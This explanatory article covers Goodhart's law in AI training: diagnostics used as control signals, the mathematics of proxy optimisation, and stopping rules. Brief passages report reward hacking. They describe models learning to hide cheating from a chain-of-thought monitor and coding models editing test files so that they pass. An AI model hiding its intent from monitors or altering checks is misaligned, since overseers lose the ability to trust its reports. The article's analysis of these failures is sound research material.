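# When a training diagnostic is also used to control training

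## Training diagnostics and how they come to steer training

A training diagnostic is a procedure that computes a number from an AI model, or from the training run that produces it, to show something about either one. Common diagnostics compute the spread of a language model's word choices, its error on text kept out of training, or the score of a small detector attached to its internal activity. Developers plot most diagnostics at first, and later use many of them to control training. They put the number into the training objective, let a program adjust settings in response to it, or use it to decide which version of the model to keep. Training can then improve the number without improving what developers wanted it to show.

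### Inside a training run

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters; a mid-sized language model has tens of billions. To train one, developers choose a loss, a single number that gets smaller as the outputs get closer to what they want. For a language model the usual loss is how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. At each step the software computes the loss on a batch of examples and then the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

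θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this gradient step a hundred thousand times or more.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. The model, now called a policy, writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, another AI model acting as judge, or a program that checks the result, such as a unit test for code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats all of these as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want.

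Diagnostics measure some of what loss and reward leave out. Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens: H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, averaged over the tokens of its responses. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69; at 99% and 1%, it is 0.056. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) treats the average over a batch as an indicator of how much the model can still explore, since reinforcement learning has nothing new to score if the model always writes the same response. Validation loss is the loss on text that the model never trains on, and it helps to distinguish learning from memorising. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as dishonesty from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output.

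A diagnostic's reading is the number it returns at a given moment. The reading can misrepresent the underlying quantity that people want to know about, even when nobody is trying to change either. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, gave two examples in a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. Near step 190,000, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, but the validation loss did not move and the model had not got worse. The team concluded that a weak shuffling method had fed the model a stretch of correlated data. In the same phase, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, but its score was much more reasonable when the team formatted the prompts differently. Test questions had leaked into the training data in this second format, and as a result the model handled the markup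 of the first format badly. The leak therefore lowered the original score, although one would expect a leak to raise it.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what happens when people use such a measurement for control comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In his own account, reposted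 online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart. In Campbell's version, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities.

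In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska report that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, and that the word "gaming" does not appear in Goodhart's original. This matters for machine learning because the effect can occur without anyone cheating. Manheim (2018) gives a classroom example in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the link between seat and grade will probably vanish, even though every student has behaved honestly. If the teacher instead announces that seat position counts towards the grade, students will compete for seats and grades will be a worse measure of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of this general kind, and gradient descent can trigger several of them without anything that could be called intent.

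### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers say that a boiler on a timer runs open loop, because the temperature of the house has no effect on it, and that a thermostat closes the loop. Training is open loop with respect to a diagnostic if the software only records the reading, and closed loop if the reading feeds back into the run, which makes it a control signal.

"Closed loop" needs the qualifier "with respect to" because every run is closed loop with respect to its own loss. Whether the loop is closed also depends on the time scale. A team may make no use of validation loss during one run but then use it to choose the settings for the next, which closes the loop across the two runs.

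A diagnostic reading can influence training through different routes, which vary in how much information they carry and how often. They therefore also vary in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly and directly they push training towards a better reading.

### Penalties and rewards

The most direct route writes the diagnostic into the loss:

L_total(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ D(θ)

Here D is the reading and the coefficient λ sets its weight. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a common case, in which developers add the policy's average entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. Reinforcement learning maximises its objective, so the extra term favours more varied output.

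When training differentiates through a diagnostic, each gradient step computes the slope of the reading with respect to every parameter, which is 32 billion numbers in a 32-billion-parameter model. Together, these slopes give the direction in which the reading improves fastest, whether or not the underlying quantity also improves. This method requires a diagnostic that is a differentiable function of the parameters. Entropy and linear probes qualify, but a count of passed unit tests does not.

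When training can't follow a diagnostic's gradient, developers can add the reading to the reward or subtract it. In its simplest form, the reinforcement-learning update multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's reward, so the diagnostic affects the update only through the reward. A batch of 1,000 responses gives 1,000 readings per step, but no information about how a reading would have changed if the response had been slightly different. The policy has to produce a response with a better reading by chance before training can reinforce it. This is slower than following the diagnostic's gradient, but it can still improve the reading. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. Once the monitor was included in the training objective, models could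 learn to keep cheating without mentioning their intent in the reasoning.

### Automatic controllers

A controller adjusts some setting of the run in order to hold a reading near a chosen value, the set-point, or inside a band. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains why one might want this. In robotics and games a fixed coefficient on the entropy term is often enough. In a language-model run with a fixed coefficient, entropy stayed steady at first and then began to swing widely after step 200, while performance levelled off. The proposed remedy changes the coefficient as the run goes along:

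λ_new = λ + β max(H_low − H, 0) − β max(H − H_high, 0)

with upper and lower limits on λ. Suppose the band runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and β is 0.01. At an entropy of 0.1 the coefficient rises by 0.001, at 0.3 it stays put, and at 0.6 it falls by 0.002. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes a more elaborate controller, which derives its target from the entropy at the start of each run and gives different coefficients to problems of different difficulty.

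These controllers base their decisions on very little information, often one averaged number per step. But they adjust the weight on an entropy term in the objective, so the full gradient of that term also enters training, and the reading determines how strongly.

Other controllers act on the update. The one in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) tries each proposed step, compares a measurement such as validation loss with the value expected under stable training, and then keeps the step or rolls the model back. This decision gives training one bit of information from the measurement per step. The paper emphasises that it uses information the training objective does not directly optimise. That is accurate for any single proposed step but less accurate for the final model, because every step kept during the run had to pass the measurement.

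### Choosing data, checkpoints and recipes

Developers can also use a diagnostic reading to choose what the model trains on. A filter might score every document once, before the run starts, and return only a list of which to keep. Or developers might change a few percentages in the data mixture partway through, which affects the parameters over thousands of later gradient steps. After the strange GSM8k result, the Marin team returned to step 160,000, replaced part of the maths data, fixed the shuffle and later added educational Python code. GSM8k rose from 54.7 to 69.1 and the coding test HumanEval from 29.3 to 42.7, but the team made too many changes at once to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

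Early stopping ends a run when a diagnostic, typically validation loss, stops improving. Checkpoint selection keeps whichever saved copy of the model scores best on a diagnostic. Neither changes the gradient steps. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints once per run passes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the diagnostic to the final model, but repeated selection among whole runs or resampled outputs can pass much more.

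In the loosest feedback loop, a researcher looks at a plot and changes the training recipe. Marin's stated method is to start training, instrument the run heavily and make changes along the way. During its 32B run, the loss kept spiking. The team noticed that the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, usually sat around 0.2 and that much larger values often came shortly before a spike. At around step 56,400 they lowered the cap on the norm from 1.0 to 0.2. When the spikes continued, they added a filter at around step 72,200 that shrank any parameter update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and they also tried skipping such updates. These measures softened the spikes but never removed them, and by step 80,000 the run was in serious trouble. Rebuilding the optimiser's internal state helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different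 optimiser failed as well. The spikes disappeared only after the team changed the architecture by adding an extra normalisation inside the attention layers.

This is close to Goodhart's complaint about money. Large norms did predict spikes, but capping them did not remove the cause, which the team attributed to the attention layers. The norm plotted after the cap also stopped being a useful warning, since it could no longer exceed 0.2. The case is not perfectly clean, because the team had accidentally switched off the update filter between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the final instability worse.

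Only a handful of decisions affected training this way in 80,000 steps, but each could change anything about the run, including the shape of the network, which no penalty term can change.

### Diagnostics with two jobs

Training diagnostics are commonly used to control training as well. Wang and colleagues, who study reward hacking (raising the measured reward while failing at the intended task), observe that the metrics for catching it during training often serve as early-stopping signals or as regularisers, which are penalty terms in the loss. They argue that this puts the metrics under continuous optimisation pressure and makes them highly susceptible to Goodhart's law. The word "continuous" fits a regulariser, which acts at every step, better than an early-stopping rule, which acts once.

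Their main example is KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard objective for training on human preferences is

maximise E[r] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Developers plot the same KL value to see whether the policy is drifting. In such a run a low reading partly reflects the size of β. It also lumps every kind of change into one number, so that a policy can take on a flattering tone at a very small cost in KL, and the survey cites severe over-optimisation of the reward under strict KL limits.

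Wang and colleagues contrast this with monitors that run after deployment, which they describe as entirely free of such pressure. That seems right only until someone retrains the model on what the monitor catches. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe developers who repeatedly strengthen their judges and reward models and then optimise new policies against them. This is also a feedback loop, though each cycle takes a long time.

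### The indirect route

Training can change a diagnostic's readings even if nobody uses them, because the diagnostic shares features with something that training does use. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests with correlated scores. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes one of the things that made students do well on both. The remaining correlation depends on other factors and will probably be weaker. Even if the teacher has only one of the tests in mind, the drilling also changes what a score on the other indicates. Spillover occurs when training on one measurement alters the reliability of another in this way. It particularly threatens held-out diagnostics, which developers keep out of training so they can use them to check the result.

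Suppose a linear probe reads activations along a direction d, and training on some reward pushes them a distance s along another direction w, with both directions of length one. To first order, the reading changes by s times the cosine of the angle between d and w, so it changes by half of s at a cosine of 0.5 and not at all at zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, applies the same kind of comparison to pairs of reward terms. It estimates each term's direction from the average difference in activations between preferred and dispreferred responses, then labels a pair aligned if the cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. The labels follow an argument by Kaufmann and colleagues that conflicting terms give a policy an incentive to hide its reasoning. However, training also changes how the network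 represents things, so a cosine near zero at the start of a run is little guarantee that it will be near zero at the end.

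## Why optimisation raises a reading faster than the quantity behind it

A diagnostic's reading m is the underlying quantity g plus an error e, and all three depend on the model's parameters θ:

m(θ) = g(θ) + e(θ)

The error e includes random variation from sampling, as well as response length, formatting habits and anything else that affects the reading m apart from the quantity it is meant to measure. When nobody optimises m, a diagnostic is good if e varies little between models. Once training optimises m, the diagnostic's quality also depends on how easily the parameters can change e, and a record of past models may contain no information about that.

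### How a gradient step divides its gain

Suppose training takes one small step uphill on m. At a learning rate of η the parameters move by η∇m, and any function of them changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement. To first order:

Δm = η |∇g + ∇e|²

Δg = η (|∇g|² + ∇g·∇e)

In the simplest case the two gradients are orthogonal, so the parameter changes that raise g fastest leave e alone. The dot product is then zero, and the genuine share of the gain is

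Δg / Δm = |∇g|² / (|∇g|² + |∇e|²)

The share is one fifth if e is twice as steep as g, and one tenth if e is three times as steep. The slope counts twice because a steeper direction takes up more of the step and also raises the reading more per unit of movement.

If the gradients are not orthogonal, the share can be negative. When ∇g·∇e is below −|∇g|², g falls from the first step while m rises. For this to happen, the error must be steeper than the quantity and point largely the other way. A judge model that scores confident wording much higher could have this effect on a model's honesty about what it doesn't know.

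A training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, comes close to a share of zero. The proxy reward (the reward that training used in place of the true one) targeted surface features of the answers, and all of these shifted strongly in the rewarded direction. The policy had found a way to collect proxy reward whether or not its answers were correct. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 per batch and the true reward 0.03. The rolling correlation between the two stayed near zero and was often slightly negative, which the paper does not interpret as real opposition.

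### A diagnostic with a correlation of 0.96

Take a reading m = u + 3v, where u is the underlying quantity and v is some habit of the model that the diagnostic also picks up. A team trains many models in the ordinary way and only records m. Across these runs u has a standard deviation of 1, v has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The term 3v then has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between m and u is

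1 / √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96

Most people would be happy with this diagnostic, but now the team trains on m. Suppose for simplicity that one parameter sets u and another sets v, so the gradient of m is (1, 3). A gradient step raises u by η and v by 3η. The reading rises by η + 3 × 3η = 10η, and only a tenth of that comes from u. To raise the reading by 10, training raises u by 1, an ordinary amount, and v by 3, which is 30 of its standard deviations and far outside anything in the earlier runs.

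The correlation weights each direction by how much it varied in the past, and the gradient does not. Multiplying each component of the step by the natural variance of that direction, which is 1 for u and 0.01 for v, restores this weighting. The step becomes η(1, 0.03), the reading rises by 1.09η, and u's share of the rise is 1/1.09, or about 92%, which is the square of the correlation. Choosing the best of several ordinary runs by m gives the same share on average if u and v are normally distributed, because selection can only use variation that the runs contain.

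A higher correlation between m and u across the ordinary runs would not have raised u's share of the gain. If v had varied by only 0.01 across those runs, the correlation would have been 0.9995, and if v had not varied at all, it would have been perfect. In both cases, a plain gradient step would still have got a tenth of its gain from u. The share does depend on the optimiser and on how strongly u and v respond to their parameters. Adam, a very common choice for language models, at first moves every parameter by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. It would raise u and v by η each and the reading by 4η, so a quarter of the gain would come from u. If v had moved a tenth as far for the same change in its parameter, a plain gradient step would have got 92% of its gain from u.

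A correlation observed during passive monitoring therefore doesn't show how the diagnostic will behave under control. That depends on how far the optimiser can move the reading with a small change to the parameters. For some diagnostics, a very small change can move the reading a lot. In many networks, for example, rescaling the layers changes sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the current parameters, without changing any outputs.

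Rescaling by natural variance is mostly useful as an illustration. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the full table of variances and covariances would have about 10²¹ entries, and no team has enough ordinary runs to estimate it. A KL penalty is similar in that it discourages a change in behaviour more strongly if the reference model would rarely have behaved that way.

The same arithmetic applies to bonus contracts. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's objective will not in general give ideal incentives, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. In a linear version, a worker divides effort a among several tasks at a cost of ½|a|², the firm gains f·a, and the performance measure is h·a. The best bonus rate is then (|f| / |h|) cos φ, where φ is the angle between f and h. For the u and v example,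 f is (1, 0) and h is (1, 3), so the best rate is 0.1. At a rate of 1, the worker puts three times as much effort into v as into u, and the firm gains 1 at a total cost of 5. At a rate of 0.1, the gain is 0.1 and the cost is 0.05. Moving a model's parameters also has side effects, such as damage to other abilities, so a small weight on an imperfect diagnostic may help in a run where a large weight would hurt.

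### The four variants in training

The u and v example shows only one way a reading can diverge from the quantity behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones, which often occur together.

The regressional variant requires only noise and selection. Suppose a team measures the accuracy of many checkpoints on 500 questions each. At an accuracy of about 70%, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. If the checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, a checkpoint that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 0.8 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because the team still ends up with a better checkpoint than it would have picked at random.

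In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the model into a region where the old relationship between the reading and the quantity behind it no longer holds. One form, called model insufficiency, comes from a simplification that was accurate enough on the original data. Suppose the true quality of an answer is x − x²/10, where x is its length in hundreds of words, and a reward model has only seen answers of up to 100 words. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.1, so the reward model learns that quality is roughly x. Training on this reward makes answers longer, which improves them up to 500 words and makes them worse after that. At 1,000 words, the true quality is back to zero but the predicted quality is 10. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in language models, where strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training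 data and for which superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

The extremal variant can also come from a change of regime, where even a correct relationship stops holding past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. In training, a judge model that reads only the first 4,000 tokens of a response would have such a boundary, since later tokens cannot affect its score.

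The causal variant involves an intervention instead of a selection, and it can occur even when everyone understands the original relationship perfectly. If careful reasoning makes a model's answers longer, and a judge gives longer answers higher scores, then scores are evidence of careful reasoning. If developers then intervene on length by imposing a minimum, scores rise without the reasoning becoming more careful, and a high score is no longer much evidence of care. An intervention can also act directly on the measurement, as Marin's cap on the gradient norm did when it held down the number that had served as a warning of loss spikes. The u and v example begins as a causal failure, because the gradient step changes v itself, and becomes an extremal one as well when v leaves its old range.

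The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a developer filters web pages with a classifier for educational text, and a publisher who knows this adds textbook phrasing to its advertising. Elsewhere on the web, textbook phrasing has nothing to do with this publisher's products. The publisher creates the connection, and the filter then makes it more common in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately as the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The training counterpart is a coding model that is rewarded for passing unit tests and learns to edit the test files. Before training, the test files were constant, and nobody thought to account for them. Calling such a model an adversary adds little unless it has goals beyond the reward, because ordinary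 policy updates are enough to produce the edits.

### How the tail of the error changes the outcome

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves precise results for pure selection, which keeps only the fraction α of a pool of candidates with the highest m. The candidates might be research papers or sets of network weights. In most of the theorems, e is independent of g. The correlation between m and g in the whole pool is ρ = 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of e divided by that of g. The theorems describe how the correlation among the survivors changes as α shrinks. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to about zero and strong if it becomes negative.

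With normal distributions for both g and e, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In a pool with ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million. But g still improves, averaging 2.4 standard deviations above the pool mean in the first group and 4.5 in the second. The correlation falls because the readings within each group are so close together that the error accounts for most of the remaining differences.

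When the error is exponential, extreme values are more common and the average quantity among survivors reaches a plateau. Let g be uniform between 0 and 1 and e exponential with a mean of 0.1. Once selection keeps only the top 10% or fewer, the correlation between the reading and g among survivors is exactly zero, and the average g stays at 0.90 however strict the selection becomes. Exponential distributions are memoryless, so however large an error a candidate needs to pass the threshold, the expected overshoot among those that pass is 0.1.

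A power-law error is worse because the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error. If the density of e falls off as x to the power of −3.5 and the threshold for m is 10, candidates with g = 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average reading of about 16.7. Candidates with g = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that pass have an average reading of 16.0. Among the survivors, the better candidates therefore tend to have lower readings. As selection tightens, the average g first rises and then falls back to its value without selection.

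| Underlying quantity g | Error e | As selection on m tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of g | Correlation falls slowly to zero; g keeps rising |
| Uniform | Exponential, independent of g | Correlation reaches zero; g levels off below its maximum |
| Uniform | Power law, independent of g | Correlation becomes negative; g rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than g, independent | Correlation approaches one; g keeps rising |
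| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than g, independent | Correlation becomes negative |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, largest where g is small | g falls to its minimum |

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to keep at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the candidates. That is about half at a correlation ρ of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and sometimes much too strict. In one of their examples, where both distributions are power laws and the error has the thicker tail, selection started to do harm only at around the top one in four million.

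El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that repeatedly suggests content to a user, asks whether the user would like more or less of something, and adjusts. The user's tastes drift towards what they have already consumed. The measure underestimated this drift, but it still correlated with the goal at 0.8 over 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about practice, which seems right for a toy model with a single user. It does show that a measure can correlate with the goal at 0.8 over the whole pool and still be a poor guide to the goal at the very top.

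The assumption of independence is a strong one, since a diagnostic may well make its largest errors on the worst models. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it and define four outcomes as the threshold for m rises:

- No Goodhart: m stays positively correlated with g among the survivors, and g goes to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but g still goes to its maximum.
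- Weak: the average g stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: g goes to its minimum.

"Strong" therefore means something different in the two papers. A uniform quantity with a power-law error is a strong case in the 2024 paper, because the correlation becomes negative, but a weak case in the 2025 paper, because g falls only to its average.

If g and e are jointly normal and g has the larger variance, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign whatever the covariance between them. The average g among candidates above a high threshold m grows approximately as

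m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of g, b the variance of e and c their covariance. This fraction is the formula for the genuine share of a gradient step, with variances in place of squared gradient lengths and the covariance in place of the dot product. In the u and v example it equals 1/1.09 with the variances and 1/10 with the gradients. The fraction is negative only if a + c is negative, and in that case m and g correlate negatively in the whole pool. So with normal distributions, selecting on a diagnostic that tracks its quantity in ordinary runs can't make the quantity worse.

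Other forms of dependence can be disastrous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, g is exponentially distributed and the error tends to be large exactly where g is small. The average g then shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the shape of the error's tail and a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10 and a scale of one, this gives about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A lighter tail therefore lowers the average g further, the reverse of the pattern under independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a case in which g goes to minus infinity although the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of g, so checking the mean and spread of a diagnostic's errors would reveal nothing unusual.

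Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such theorems that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and that a strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. The first claim is persuasive if developers have only past data, because those data contain few cases from the tail. The second depends on what the errors of real diagnostics look like, which Majka and El-Mhamdi list as a subject for future study.

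The theorems are also easy to misapply. They describe selection from a fixed pool, but gradient training can produce models that the pool would never have contained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow the pool to consist of networks after 100,000 steps of training, but then the relevant tail is that of those networks' errors, and data from earlier, unoptimised models may be a poor guide to it.

### The geometry of a rising and falling reward

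*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that, given a bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, one can stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Each consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is typically a little below one.

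A policy's occupancy measure x is a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted at the same rate as later rewards. The policy's expected total discounted reward is the dot product x·R, where R is the list of rewards. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon.

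In this picture, the proxy reward R₁ and the true reward R₀ are two fixed directions, and training on the proxy moves through the polytope in whatever direction raises R₁ fastest. Suppose the angle φ between R₁ and R₀, measured within the polytope's own dimensions, is 40°. In the interior, training moves straight along R₁. If R₁ and R₀ both have length one, each unit of distance there raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 40°, or about 0.77.

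Eventually the walk hits a wall and has to slide along it. If the line perpendicular to the wall is 30° from R₁, the walk turns by 60° and the proxy gains only 0.5 per unit. If that turn is away from R₀, the walk ends up 100° from R₀, and the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy keeps rising. If the perpendicular had been 50° from R₁, the walk would have turned by only 40°, and the true reward would have kept rising by 0.17 per unit. In this flat case, the true reward falls when φ is larger than the angle between R₁ and the perpendicular. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance can only go down along such a walk. The perpendiculars to later walls are therefore closer to R₁, which explains why more optimisation brings more risk.

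To find out how common this is, they generated small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff edge, trees, and random transition tables with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two into ten proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Drops were larger when φ was larger and when the policy gave more weight to the distant future, but the number of states made no clear difference. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of the rate for language models, but the results show that the effect can occur without a clever policy or a badly designed reward.

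### The stopping rule and its price

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. Developers choose an angle φ that they believe is at least as large as the true one, and end training at the first step i where

(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| < sin φ · |R₁|

Here J₁ is a policy's expected proxy reward, so the left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance in the polytope. As before, only the part of R₁ that lies within the polytope's dimensions counts. In the example, sin 40° is 0.64, so the rule stops the walk at the first kind of wall, where the gain is 0.5, and lets it continue along the second kind, where the gain is 0.77.

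The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If R₀ had been 40° from R₁ on the other side, the walk would have turned towards it at the first wall and the true reward would have risen by 0.94 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped the walk there. In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% on the random tables, where the median loss was close to zero, to about 44% on the cliff grids.

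If the chosen φ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. The other assumption is that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing during training. Karwowski and colleagues note that if this assumption fails, the rule only stops at a worse point, and the true reward still doesn't fall. Developers also have to compute occupancy measures, which for a language model would mean a frequency for every possible next token after every possible text. They can estimate these from samples, but the estimates may be noisy and require a lot of computation.

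John Wentworth objected to the choice of φ in the comments on the team's blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. In the classic stories, such as a bounty on snakes that leads people to farm them, the proxy works in one regime and is completely wrong in another, rather than being slightly off everywhere. In his view, assuming a modest bound on the angle therefore excludes the problem. A co-author of the paper replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards that look close in the situations current policies visit can still be far apart by this measure. The co-author added that many of the quantities involved are hard to estimate, and saw the results as mainly useful for training schemes that keep re-estimating the distance as the policy changes.

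The u and v example shows how large the mistake can be. The angle between m and u is about 17° in units of natural variation, but about 72° in the coordinates in which the gradient moves. A team that estimated the angle from its ordinary runs would think a threshold of 0.29 (sin 17°) was safe, when it needed 0.95 (sin 72°).

Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. A game character who learns to move right also becomes more likely to fall into the first pit, so a reward for falling into pits would at first rise together with the proxy, and the rule would have to guard against it. Someone replied that a bound on the angle excludes such opposed rewards. That is true, but only if there are grounds for the bound, and the paper gives no method for establishing them without at least some access to the true reward.

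### When optimising a proxy does no harm

The safest case is a reading that is accurate everywhere, including for models that training has not yet produced. If the reading m is always within δ of the quantity g, then the model with the highest m has a g within 2δ of the best possible. This holds for any optimiser and any amount of optimisation pressure. But the accuracy condition is very demanding, and ordinary validation data can't establish it.

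A large error is harmless too if training can't influence it. Suppose an evaluation draws new questions at random each time, and its score varies by several points from luck. Changing the parameters doesn't change the average of this error, so its gradient is zero on average and the whole expected gain is genuine. Choosing the run with the best score, however, favours lucky runs. A nuisance like v that never varies between ordinary runs can't affect that choice, though training can exploit it. The same diagnostic can therefore be safe for choosing among runs and unsafe as a training objective, or the reverse.

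For reinforcement learning, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors in a reward do damage. In their simplest setting each possible output y has its own score, called a logit, that determines its probability π(y), and training changes this logit at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the proxy reward of the output and V is the policy's current average reward. An output with a reward below the starting average will generally lose probability, so it usually makes no difference whether its reward is slightly or completely wrong. The exception is an output that was in truth the best one.

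Some errors in a proxy reward even help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with a probability of 30%, an excellent answer worth 1 with a probability of 0.1%, and worthless answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.151. The logit of the mediocre answer then grows at a rate of 0.105 and that of the excellent one at 0.00085, about 120 times more slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero stops training from reinforcing it. They conclude that, on tasks with checkable answers, partial credit can hurt if the model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

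These proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, but the idea carries over to real language models to some extent. Shang and colleagues modified ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, to count harmful errors more heavily. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the modified versions were typically better than the original at predicting performance after training, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

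They also prove that wrong rewards on rare outputs have little effect, provided the initial probability of those outputs is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. If the reward errors and the outputs' features have a size of at most one, and the policy may end up at most 1% away from the one that correct rewards would have produced, the limit is about one in a million after one unit of training time and one in 24 billion after two. This is a worst-case bound, so the real tolerance is probably much larger. But an exploit with a high enough reward still gains probability at every step, slowly at first and then faster. In the simple setting above, all else equal, an exploit that starts at one response in a million takes roughly a thousand times as long to become common as one that starts at one in a thousand.

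## What automatic control does to correlations

Automatic control can make a diagnostic uninformative even if training never exploits the diagnostic's errors. A good controller keeps the reading near its set-point whatever else happens in the run, so the reading stops rising and falling with its causes. Correlations between the reading and those causes in the logs will then often be near zero or have the wrong sign.

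### Friedman's thermostat

In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Milton Friedman compared the US Federal Reserve to a thermostat. He started from the identity MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often each dollar changes hands), P is the price level and y is output. To keep prices stable, the Fed has to change M to offset changes in V and y, and Friedman thought it had learned to do this around 1985. As velocity climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997, the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell back, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout.

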